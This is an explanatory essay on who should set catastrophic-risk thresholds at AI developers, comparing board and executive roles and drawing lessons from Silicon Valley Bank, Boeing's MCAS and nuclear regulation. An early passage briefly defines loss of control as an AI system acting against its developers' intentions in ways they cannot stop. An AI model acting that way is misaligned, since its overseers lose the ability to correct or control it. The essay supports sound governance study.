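# Boards, Executives and Catastrophic-Risk Thresholds at AI Developers

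## Who decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which state when a model has become too dangerous to train further, use inside the company or release. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. A safety framework lists the developer's thresholds, the tests for them and the safeguards the developer must have in place once a model crosses one. Thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

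The thresholds mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control. In catastrophic misuse, people use a model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse.

No test can show that a model has zero chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that trains or releases a model therefore accepts some risk, even if nobody has written down how much. Whoever makes that decision has in effect chosen the amount, and may be the chief executive, a committee of senior managers or the board of directors. The people who would bear most of the harm are outside the company and usually have no say.

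### Boards, executives and the four decisions

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and other senior managers run the business day to day. Directors meet periodically and rely largely on what managers report to them. Some directors are executives, founders or investors' representatives. Independent directors are not employees and have no material financial ties to the company beyond board service. Investors sometimes also get a board observer, who may attend meetings and receive papers but not vote. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

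Board oversight here means directors approve policy, monitor management and, where they have the power, reverse its decisions. Executive setting means the chief executive or senior managers set the thresholds themselves, whether or not they inform the board. Most real arrangements mix the two, so it helps to consider four decisions separately.

Setting and using a threshold involves four decisions, and control over one does not bring control over the others. Someone drafts the threshold, choosing the harm, the level and the test. Someone approves it as company policy. Someone applies it to each new model, judging whether the test results cross the line and whether the safeguards are good enough. Eventually, someone changes the threshold or waives it for a particular model. A board that approves a strict threshold may still have little control over what happens if managers apply it and have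 the authority to rewrite it. Saying that a company's board "oversees safety" therefore doesn't specify which of the four decisions, if any, the directors make.

### Risk tolerance, risk threshold, capability threshold

A risk tolerance is the amount of a given harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that a company is willing to accept. Banks call their overall tolerance their "risk appetite". A risk threshold is a stated level of estimated risk above which the company must stop an activity or make it safer. Writers on risk often use the two terms interchangeably, but a tolerance concerns the harm itself, while a threshold is compared with an estimate, which can be wrong.

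Older industries have numerical risk thresholds, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries use a pair of thresholds like this. When a risk falls between the two, operators must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

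AI developers have mostly preferred capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated model ability, such as giving substantial help to a novice making a biological weapon, that triggers required safeguards, with no probability attached. The main attraction is that testers can measure what a model is able to do far more easily than they can estimate the chance that somebody will kill people with it. However, a capability threshold may correspond to almost any level of risk. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers seemed to ask whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and much less often how likely the harm was. Companies are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that their published capability thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model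 has crossed one.

Capability thresholds and risk tolerances are connected. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Fixing any two of the model's ability, the strength of the safeguards and the risk tolerance determines the third. A manager who chooses a capability threshold and the safeguards to go with it has therefore also chosen a risk tolerance, perhaps without noticing. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no developer had explicitly set a tolerance in terms of probability and severity, so developers were setting it implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a way that most outsiders could not discern.

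### A worked example

The company and all the numbers in this example are invented.

For example, a board might decide that the company's model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a misuse event that kills 1,000 people. The company's analysts assume that 100 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each attempt has a 1 in a million chance of success without the model and a 3 in a million chance with it. The model then adds 2 in a million per attempt, or 2 in 10,000 a year over 100 attempts. This is twice the board's limit, so the company may not release the model as it is.

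The engineers then build safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk. The remaining added risk is 2 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the tolerance, so management can release the model.

If another, equally competent analyst expects 1,000 attempts a year, the same safeguards on the same model leave an added risk of 2 in 10,000, which breaches the threshold.

| Assumed attempts a year | Added yearly risk, no safeguards | Added yearly risk, 90% stopped | Within the tolerance of 1 in 10,000? |
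|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 | Only with safeguards |
| 500 | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly at the limit, with safeguards |
| 1,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | No |

Whether the company may release its model therefore depends on whether the true number of attempts is above or below 500, which nobody at the company can look up. Governments hold most of the intelligence about who might attempt an attack, as Koessler and colleagues note, while companies know what their models can do and how customers use them.

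The result also depends on whether the board counts added or total risk, and over what period. The board in the example set its tolerance for added risk. Had it meant total risk, 100 attempts at 1 in a million each would have used up the whole allowance before the model existed. Koessler and colleagues prefer to count added risk where a danger already exists without AI, but they find it unclear what the baseline should be, particularly whether it should include competitors' models. If it includes models that competitors are expected to release, every company can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will. A twelve-month period suits a company's planning cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, and a one-year count would miss harm that occurs in the third year.

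Even the tolerance has no obvious right value. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the same paper reports that the UK Health and Safety Commission deems a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment sets its limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. The invented board's tolerance equals the British limit and is 100,000 times looser than the Swiss one.

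A board that approves the risk threshold but not the method of estimating the risk therefore leaves much of the decision to management. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000 to constrain management, directors would also have to approve the main assumptions, or at least insist on seeing how the estimate changes under different ones.

### Combining the two kinds of threshold

Although such estimates are fragile, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies still define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely primarily on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds requires a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. Analysts use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable unless the company added safeguards.

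The paper's first argument for risk thresholds is that they deal directly with harm to society, whereas a capability threshold is a proxy and may be attached to an ability that turns out to be harmless. A further argument is that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to claim afterwards that whatever risk it has run was acceptable. However, the company may still be tempted to understate its risk estimate. If it wants to release a model and knows that the limit is 1 in 10,000, it has every reason to arrive at 0.9 in 10,000, and the uncertainty in the inputs gives it room to do so. One remedy in the paper is to have different assessors judge separate stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it, so that no one of them controls the final figure.

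Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions for as long as the estimates remain unreliable. A company might, for example, learn that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave it unchanged, because it distrusts the estimate or values the benefits. This advice is sensible, but it makes it more important who decides, since a threshold that only informs decisions leaves somebody with discretion. They mostly write about what "the company" should do, though they suggest that a breach could trigger a duty to notify the board or the regulator, who might then have a right to veto the activity.

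### Board, executives or regulators

The main argument for having the board approve thresholds is that managers have a conflict of interest. They answer for launch dates and revenue, so a threshold that delays a release hurts them directly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes the board as the only body that oversees senior managers' decisions and has the specific task of looking further ahead than they do. Its scheme, which borrows from banking and other established industries, separates several roles. A risk owner is a senior manager who is responsible for a particular risk and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the risk owners but does not make those decisions. The board, usually through an audit or risk committee, oversees senior management as a whole. Audit is a separate check on whether the system works, and internal auditors report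 to the board's audit committee so that the managers whose work they examine cannot pressure them. Published frameworks were far from this in 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 12 developers a median score of 20% for risk governance.

Relying on the board has two problems. Directors see what managers show them, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* itself warns that incentives to report good news at each level of a company can filter out bad news. The more fundamental problem is that an independent director, even with no bonus that depends on a launch, still has duties to a company that profits from it. Board approval can therefore correct a conflict between the managers and the company, but it does much less about a conflict between the company and everyone else.

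The argument for letting executives set the tolerance rests on knowledge and speed. Neither Koessler's group nor Campos's reaches that conclusion, but both make points that support it. The people who run the tests understand the model better than a director who reads a summary, and AI risks change quickly enough that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* calls for a clear escalation process so that senior managers can decide fast. A board that met every quarter could not sensibly rule on each new test result.

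This is a good case for letting executives draft and apply thresholds, but a weaker one for letting them choose the tolerance. Knowing what a model can do doesn't give engineers special expertise in judging how many deaths, at what probability, are acceptable in return for its benefits. The tolerance also doesn't need to be set in a hurry. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* places this decision in the planning phase, before the final training run begins, partly because commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches.

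The argument for letting regulators decide is that the harms fall on the public, so a public body should set the limit. Both papers accept this in principle. Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, and Campos and colleagues point to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. This would be difficult in practice, because a regulator would have to check companies' estimates case by case and might need to produce its own, while knowing less about the models than the companies do. If no regulator has set a limit, Campos and colleagues want developers to set a tolerance explicitly, consult the public about it and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

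These positions are partly compatible because they concern different decisions. A regulator could set the risk tolerance, executives could draft and apply the capability thresholds, and a board could approve the drafts, receive reports of breaches and control any changes. The hard disagreement is over who should set the tolerance when no regulator has done so. In that case, the conflict-of-interest argument seems to deserve more weight than the argument from speed.

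### What experts told the surveys

Experts dislike companies deciding alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, of whom 166 took part, and asked how far they agreed with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 people answered the items on who should set thresholds. Leaving the decision to AI companies alone had a mean score of −1.43, the lowest in the whole survey. Leaving it to companies for now and to governments eventually scored −1.03, and governments alone scored −0.42. Respondents were neutral on governments and companies sharing the job (−0.03). They favoured a panel that includes governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, which scored 1.08.

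Respondents also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score overall). They thought a company should notify its board when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.20), and supported telling an independent public body almost as strongly (1.16). Private-sector respondents supported telling the public body less (0.5 on average) than the others did (1.33).

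However, the survey provides little evidence on whether boards or executives should decide. None of its five options for who should set thresholds distinguished a company's directors from its managers, and notifying a board is much weaker than asking its permission. The sample also leaned towards policy circles, since 268 of the 379 invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts. Schuett also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, so the survey and that paper come from overlapping groups.

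An earlier, smaller survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), was sent to 92 experts from AI developers, academia and civil society, and 51 responded. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices listed, and 98% agreed with third-party audits of models. The paper suggests that abstract wording may have raised agreement, since it is easy to favour a practice when nobody has specified how it would work. Enterprise risk management, the company-wide function that would support a chief risk officer, drew the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 25.5%, which is consistent with the low governance scores of 2025.

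### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. It is called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board, and must then monitor it. They breach the duty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it.

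The leading modern case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries that killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors on the company's behalf. According to the complaint, managers had received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014, while the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. The board's minutes recorded some favourable news, such as an audit that "went well", but did not mention the positive tests. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to proceed. It did not decide whether the directors were liable.

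The directors had argued that Blue Bell complied with food regulations, had safety manuals and commissioned audits. The court replied that these showed at best what management was doing, not that the board had any system of its own for monitoring a "mission critical" risk. An AI developer could be in a fairly similar position if it tests its models thoroughly but its directors have no regular means of learning the results.

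Until then, such claims had rarely survived a motion to dismiss. The law firm Sidley, in *Board’s Good-Faith Oversight of “Mission Critical” Risks Insulates Directors from “Caremark” Claim* (2022), counted five that survived in the three years from 2019, including one against Boeing's directors. But the duty remains narrow. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (2022), explains that a board is protected from claims that it failed in its oversight if it creates and monitors a reasonable system in good faith.

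The system does not have to work. In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court said it was not judging effectiveness after the fact, and it listed earlier cases that directors had won despite serious harm. Courts dismissed claims against General Motors' directors after customers had died and against Citigroup's directors after the bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, because both companies had some system for reporting or monitoring risk. Directors also have wide discretion over the system's design and how much detail they receive.

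The *Caremark* duty also does not require directors to choose a risk tolerance. *Marchand* concerns a company's central compliance risks, and detailed federal and state rules already governed food safety, the risk in that case. It is less clear how far a developer's voluntary threshold counts as a compliance matter, though AI-specific laws narrow the gap between such thresholds and legal requirements. The public cannot enforce the duty, because the claim belongs to the company and shareholders bring it on the company's behalf. A board could probably satisfy *Caremark* by receiving regular reports on its models' dangerous capabilities and reading them carefully, even if it left every threshold to the chief executive.

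## Banks: Silicon Valley Bank and the board-approved risk appetite

The *Caremark* duty lets directors leave the risk tolerance to managers, but since the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators have expected the board of a large bank to approve a written statement of how much risk the bank will take. Regulators also specify who reports breaches and who checks that everyone else is doing their job. Probably no other industry divides these responsibilities as explicitly.

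In November 2013, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published its *Principles for an Effective Risk Appetite Framework* as part of the effort to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". In its consultation on the draft, it had asked for a risk appetite statement that managers could act on, numerical limits, and defined roles for the board, senior management and business units. The risk-management writer Norman Marks thinks risk appetite is a flawed concept, though he accepts that many firms have to use it.

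The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2014), which supervises nationally chartered US banks, cited these principles when it adopted its own guidelines, known as the heightened standards (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D).

### How a bank sets and enforces its limits

The heightened standards rely on three lines of defence, as defined in the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The first is the business units that create risk, such as lending teams, which must manage the risk they create. The second is an independent risk management function, which oversees the risk-taking and makes its own assessment. The third is internal audit.

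Management first drafts the risk appetite statement. A bank might state, for instance, that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates must not reduce the value of its equity by more than 20%.

The board or its risk committee then reviews and approves the statement. According to the OCC's (2025) summary of its guidelines, the board or a committee should also approve the risk governance framework, the wider written policy on who does what. Any significant change to the framework needs the same approval. Directors may rely on reports from risk managers and auditors, but the OCC expects them to "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management's proposals. At least two directors should be independent.

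Management next turns the bank-wide appetite into limits for the business units. Independent risk managers compare the units' actual risks with those limits. The guidelines cover when and how to report a breach, what the report should contain, and when a problem should go to the chief executive, the board or its risk committee. The bank should also tell the OCC about breaches. Internal auditors check whether all of this happens. They keep an inventory of the bank's material processes and report the root causes of serious problems to the board's audit committee.

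According to the trade magazine Banking Exchange, the board also appoints the chief executive and appoints or approves the heads of audit and risk, so a chief executive cannot install a friendly risk officer without the board's agreement. After comments from the industry, the OCC clarified that directors should not take over management's responsibilities. Managers therefore draft and apply the limits, while the board approves them and controls significant changes to the framework.

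### The proposal to exempt most large banks

On December 23, 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold for these rules from $50 billion in average assets to $700 billion. Mayer Brown's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* (2026) reports that this would reduce the number of organisations covered from 31 to five. Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026) counts individual banks and reports a reduction from 38 to eight.

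The OCC argued that the guidelines were too prescriptive and that exempting some banks would give their boards more time to oversee strategy and material risks. It would keep the power to apply the guidelines to a smaller bank with unusually complex or risky operations, but expected to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

The comment period ended on March 2, 2026, and it remains unconfirmed whether the OCC has adopted the higher figure. Appendix D was still part of the federal regulations in August 2026. *OCC Heightened Standards (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D)*, a listing by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, records an amendment that took effect on June 9, 2026, but the listing alone does not establish that the amendment raised the threshold.

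### The limits Silicon Valley Bank broke

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, so the proposed threshold would exempt a bank of its size. The heightened standards never applied to Silicon Valley Bank itself because it held a California charter and the Federal Reserve supervised it, as the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* explains. But the Federal Reserve's own rules for large banks also covered risk committees and required an experienced chief risk officer, and the bank's board set a risk appetite statement.

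Most of what the public knows about the bank's internal limits comes from the review that the Federal Reserve (2023) published on April 28, 2023, seven weeks after the bank failed. The reviewers wrote with hindsight and were partly judging their own institution, but their evidence on limits and board papers is unusually detailed because they could read the bank's internal documents.

The bank held deposits from technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term government and mortgage-backed bonds. These bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Depositors could withdraw their money at any time, and 94% of it was not federally insured.

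Banks measure interest-rate risk mainly through net interest income and the economic value of equity. Net interest income is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, usually projected about a year ahead. The economic value of equity, a longer-term measure, is the present value of what the bank expects to receive minus the present value of what it expects to pay out. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the board's risk appetite statement included only the income measure, and tested it only against a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point over twelve months. The statement included no test for rising rates.

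The bank had limits on economic value, but the board's risk appetite statement did not include them. The bank had breached these limits on and off since 2017, and an internal chart shows the measure outside its limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. The bank's interest-rate policy did not describe how the bank had chosen the limits or what managers had to report if a breach was prolonged.

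### Changing the assumptions

To calculate economic value, a bank has to assume how long depositors will leave their money there. In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank began assuming that deposits would stay longer, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve found the change poorly supported, because the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data on them, and rising interest rates tend to make depositors leave sooner.

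An invented example shows why this assumption matters. A bank owns bonds worth $100 and owes its depositors $90, leaving $10 of equity. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose roughly 1% of their value for each year of their duration, a measure of how long the bank waits for its money. Bonds with a duration of five years lose about $5. The deposits partly offset this loss because low-interest funding is more valuable when rates are higher. The longer the bank assumes depositors will stay, the larger the offset.

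| | Assumed deposit duration: 2 years | Assumed deposit duration: 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the bonds | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Offset from the deposits | $1.80 | $3.60 |
| Net loss | $3.20 | $1.40 |
| Net loss as a share of equity | 32% | 14% |

If the limit is 20%, the new assumption brings the bank back within it, even though the bank's bonds and deposits have not changed.

The relief at Silicon Valley Bank was temporary. Interest rates kept rising, customers moved money into accounts that paid interest, and the measure breached its limits again. The bank also took on more risk between March and July 2022 by removing the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, because managers had become more worried about rates falling.

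Something similar happened with its liquidity, its ability to raise cash quickly. From July 2022 the Federal Reserve required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, as estimated by the bank's own stress test. The bank repeatedly failed that test and was roughly $18 billion short at the end of August. In October management revised two sets of assumptions, cutting the estimated 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish what management had intended, but concluded that changing assumptions "is not an appropriate way to restore compliance with limits". Management was also trying to expand the bank's access to funding, but had not finished by March 2023.

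### The missing risk officer and the board's information

The second and third lines of defence should have challenged these changes, but both were weak. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, after supervisors and the bank concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The search for a replacement took until December, and for those eight months a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran risk management. The group that monitored financial risk tended to collaborate with the business rather than challenge it. Internal auditors had been finding problems with the interest-rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get them fixed. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, and included no risk measures.

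At least some directors knew about the interest-rate breaches, because reports of them went to the board's risk committee. But the Federal Reserve found no evidence that management had told the full board that the bank had been over its economic-value limits for years. The full board also learned late about the bank's liquidity problem. According to the Federal Reserve, management's updates did not properly highlight it until November 2022, when the bank had been failing its stress tests for months.

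The directors had other warnings. In May 2022 supervisors sent the bank three findings that required immediate attention, including that the board's oversight of risk management was inadequate. A board paper in August listed gaps in the risk programme, two years after the bank began working to meet the stricter standards for large banks. Banking Dive, citing the company's 2023 proxy statement, reported that the risk committee had more than doubled its meetings, to 18. But the board materials for January and February 2023 contain no sign that directors were paying more attention to the restructuring the bank would announce in March.

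### The run

By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15.2 billion less than their value in its accounts, compared with $1.3 billion less a year earlier. The bank's total equity capital was $15.5 billion.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. Requests for another $100 billion were pending for March 10, the day California's regulator closed the bank. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General gives a revised estimate of $16.1 billion for the loss to the federal deposit insurance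 fund.

### What a director could have found in the board papers

All four decisions went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. Drafting and approval failed together because the risk appetite statement that the board adopted left out economic value, the measure that was showing a serious problem. A director could have noticed the omission without knowing much about bond mathematics, by comparing the statement with the bank's list of internal limits, which included economic value.

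The failure to apply the limits lasted longer. The risk committee received reports of breaches, and the breaches continued. The obvious questions for a committee member to ask were how long the bank had been over the limit and what management had done about it since the last meeting. Telling the full board would have given more people the chance to ask, but it might not have been enough, since the board's members lacked experience of large banks and the better-informed committee had not solved the problem.

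The failure easiest to overlook is that management changed an assumption in the model behind the limit on economic value. This had much the same effect as loosening the limit but attracted less attention. Nothing in the Federal Reserve's account suggests that management asked directors to loosen the limit itself. A director could have spotted this by asking whether the bank's holdings had changed by as much as the estimate of risk had. In April 2022 they had not, and the bank had already begun to remove its hedges. The comparison would have been automatic if the bank had required managers to report results under both the old and new assumptions whenever they changed a model.

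Supervisors saw much of this but were slow to act. Examiners had evidence of the economic-value breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding about them, and an internal Federal Reserve report recorded a breach in late 2021. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers, mostly on other matters. Supervisors were slow partly because the bank was profitable and nothing had yet gone wrong, which they treated as a reason to worry less about weak risk management.

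In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell argued that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about compliance processes and governance rather than the financial risks that caused the bank to fail. The OCC cited his testimony in support of its 2025 proposal. The inspector general partly agrees with him, having found that supervisors of large banks tend to concentrate on risk management processes and should have looked harder at the effect of rising rates. But these criticisms are a weak argument against having boards approve and enforce limits, because the economic-value limit was itself a measure of financial risk, and the governance failure was that nobody made the bank comply with it.

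### Whether AI developers could use the same arrangement

Banks have three advantages that AI developers lack. The first is data on losses. A bank can compare its model's forecasts with what happened. In November 2022, supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank that its simulations were unreliable because they had predicted rising income while income fell. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI rest largely on judgment and can be corrected from experience only very slowly. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100, there is still about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an attack, and the developer could easily take the absence of attacks as proof that its estimate was right.

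The difference is smaller than it looks, though. Silicon Valley Bank's survival depended on how its depositors would behave when rates rose, and the bank also relied on judgment to predict that. It had little history with its newest depositors, and no large bank had ever lost deposits so quickly.

Banks also have capital to absorb losses. A board that sets its risk appetite somewhat too high may lose money, learn from it and tighten the limit. If the capital runs out, deposit insurance protects at least the insured customers. No reserve can absorb a mass-casualty attack. An AI developer would have to build a safety margin into the threshold, for example by requiring safeguards well before a model reaches the ability the developer fears.

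The third advantage is permanent supervision. In 2021, the Federal Reserve expanded its team for Silicon Valley Bank from about eight people to 20. The team could examine the bank, rate it and demand changes. As far as is publicly known, no AI developer has a standing team of public examiners with comparable powers. Supervision did not prevent the bank's failure, but without it a developer's board has fewer independent sources of information and depends more on its managers.

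These differences make it risky to copy a bank's numerical limits, but they matter much less for the steps around those limits. A board can approve a capability threshold and the test for it without a reliable probability of catastrophe. It can also insist that any result above the threshold be reported to every director within a few days, and require an independent risk officer to send the report and an auditor to check that it was complete. Silicon Valley Bank's record supports this argument, since its numerical limit gave years of warning but the steps that should have followed a breach were missing or weak.

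The reply is limited because escalation needs a trigger. The bank's breaches were hard to deny because they were numbers on a chart. A threshold such as "substantial help to a novice" is much more open to interpretation, so a manager who wants to release a model can conclude that it falls just short, and the directors may hear nothing. The board would therefore need to see close calls as well as breaches, and any disagreement among the people who judged the tests. It would also need to approve changes to the tests and the required safeguards, particularly when managers propose them shortly before a release, as has happened with Anthropic's policy.

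## Aircraft and nuclear plants: Boeing and Tokyo Electric

A bank's board chooses its own risk appetite, but for aircraft makers and nuclear operators a public authority decides how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The company then has to show that its aircraft or plant stays within that limit. The limit constrains the company only if someone reliably checks whether the company meets it. At Boeing and at Tokyo Electric, which owns the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, managers did much of the checking themselves.

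### The limits that regulators set

Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the agency interpreted in 1988 guidance as about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. The figure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 different system failures could destroy an airliner, and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit is about one in a billion per flight-hour for each type of failure, and about one in ten million for all of them together.

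Less serious failures may happen more often. Manufacturers commonly sort them into four classes:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
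| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

How engineers classify a failure largely determines the design. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flight-hours. If engineers classify the result as major, one sensor is enough. If they classify it as catastrophic, the sensor fails 10,000 times more often than allowed, and the rule against single failures would exclude a one-sensor design at any failure rate. The engineers could add a second sensor and let the software act only when both agree. The chance of two false readings in the same flight-hour would then be 1 in 10 billion, if the sensors fail independently.

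The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals on the risk to people who live near a plant. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal allows a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

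Deaths outside a plant are hard to estimate, so the NRC also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for an earlier event, damage to the reactor's core. The commission endorsed it in 1990 as a supplement to the 1986 goals. If all of the roughly 94 American reactors exactly met it, the country could expect about one core-damage accident per century, and the containment buildings should keep most of the radioactive material inside. Like a capability threshold, the benchmark stands in for a harm that is harder to measure. The NRC uses the goals and the benchmark to guide its rules and decisions, not as legal limits for each plant.

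### How Boeing classified MCAS

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to fly so much like the previous 737 that airlines would not have to train their pilots in simulators. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

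Boeing's engineers classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". They assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. Under that assumption, the single sensor was acceptable. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

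In 2016, after the original analysis, Boeing also extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the amount the software could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

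In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures was in force throughout, but it did not apply to MCAS because Boeing had put the failure in a different class, based on an assumption about how quickly pilots react. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, thought the motive was partly commercial. In a passage of its report quoted by Good Morning America, it concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty to avoid more FAA scrutiny and pilot training. The committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020),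 blames engineers who made faulty assumptions, managers who were not open about them, and an FAA whose oversight was "grossly insufficient". The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, but its technical findings broadly agree with those of other investigations.

The FAA had also delegated part of the checking to Boeing. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees approve some design work on the agency's behalf. Critics told Good Morning America that this was a conflict of interest. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied the system was broken but conceded it could be improved. Some delegation is probably unavoidable, because the FAA could not employ enough engineers to recheck an entire airliner.

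### What Boeing's directors heard

Boeing shareholders obtained board minutes and emails, then sued the directors in Delaware for breach of the *Caremark* duty. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, the board did not discuss safety regularly, and managers had no standing obligation to report on it. The audit committee handled risk, but mainly financial risk. Directors therefore had no routine way of learning how engineers had classified MCAS, or that a test pilot had disagreed.

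The board was also slow to respond to the first crash. It held its first call about the accident on November 23, 2018, more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the directors postponed an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

Regulators had hardly acted more decisively. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already warned pilots what to do if the system activated in error, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A director who asked management whether the FAA still considered the plane safe would have been told, truthfully, that it did.

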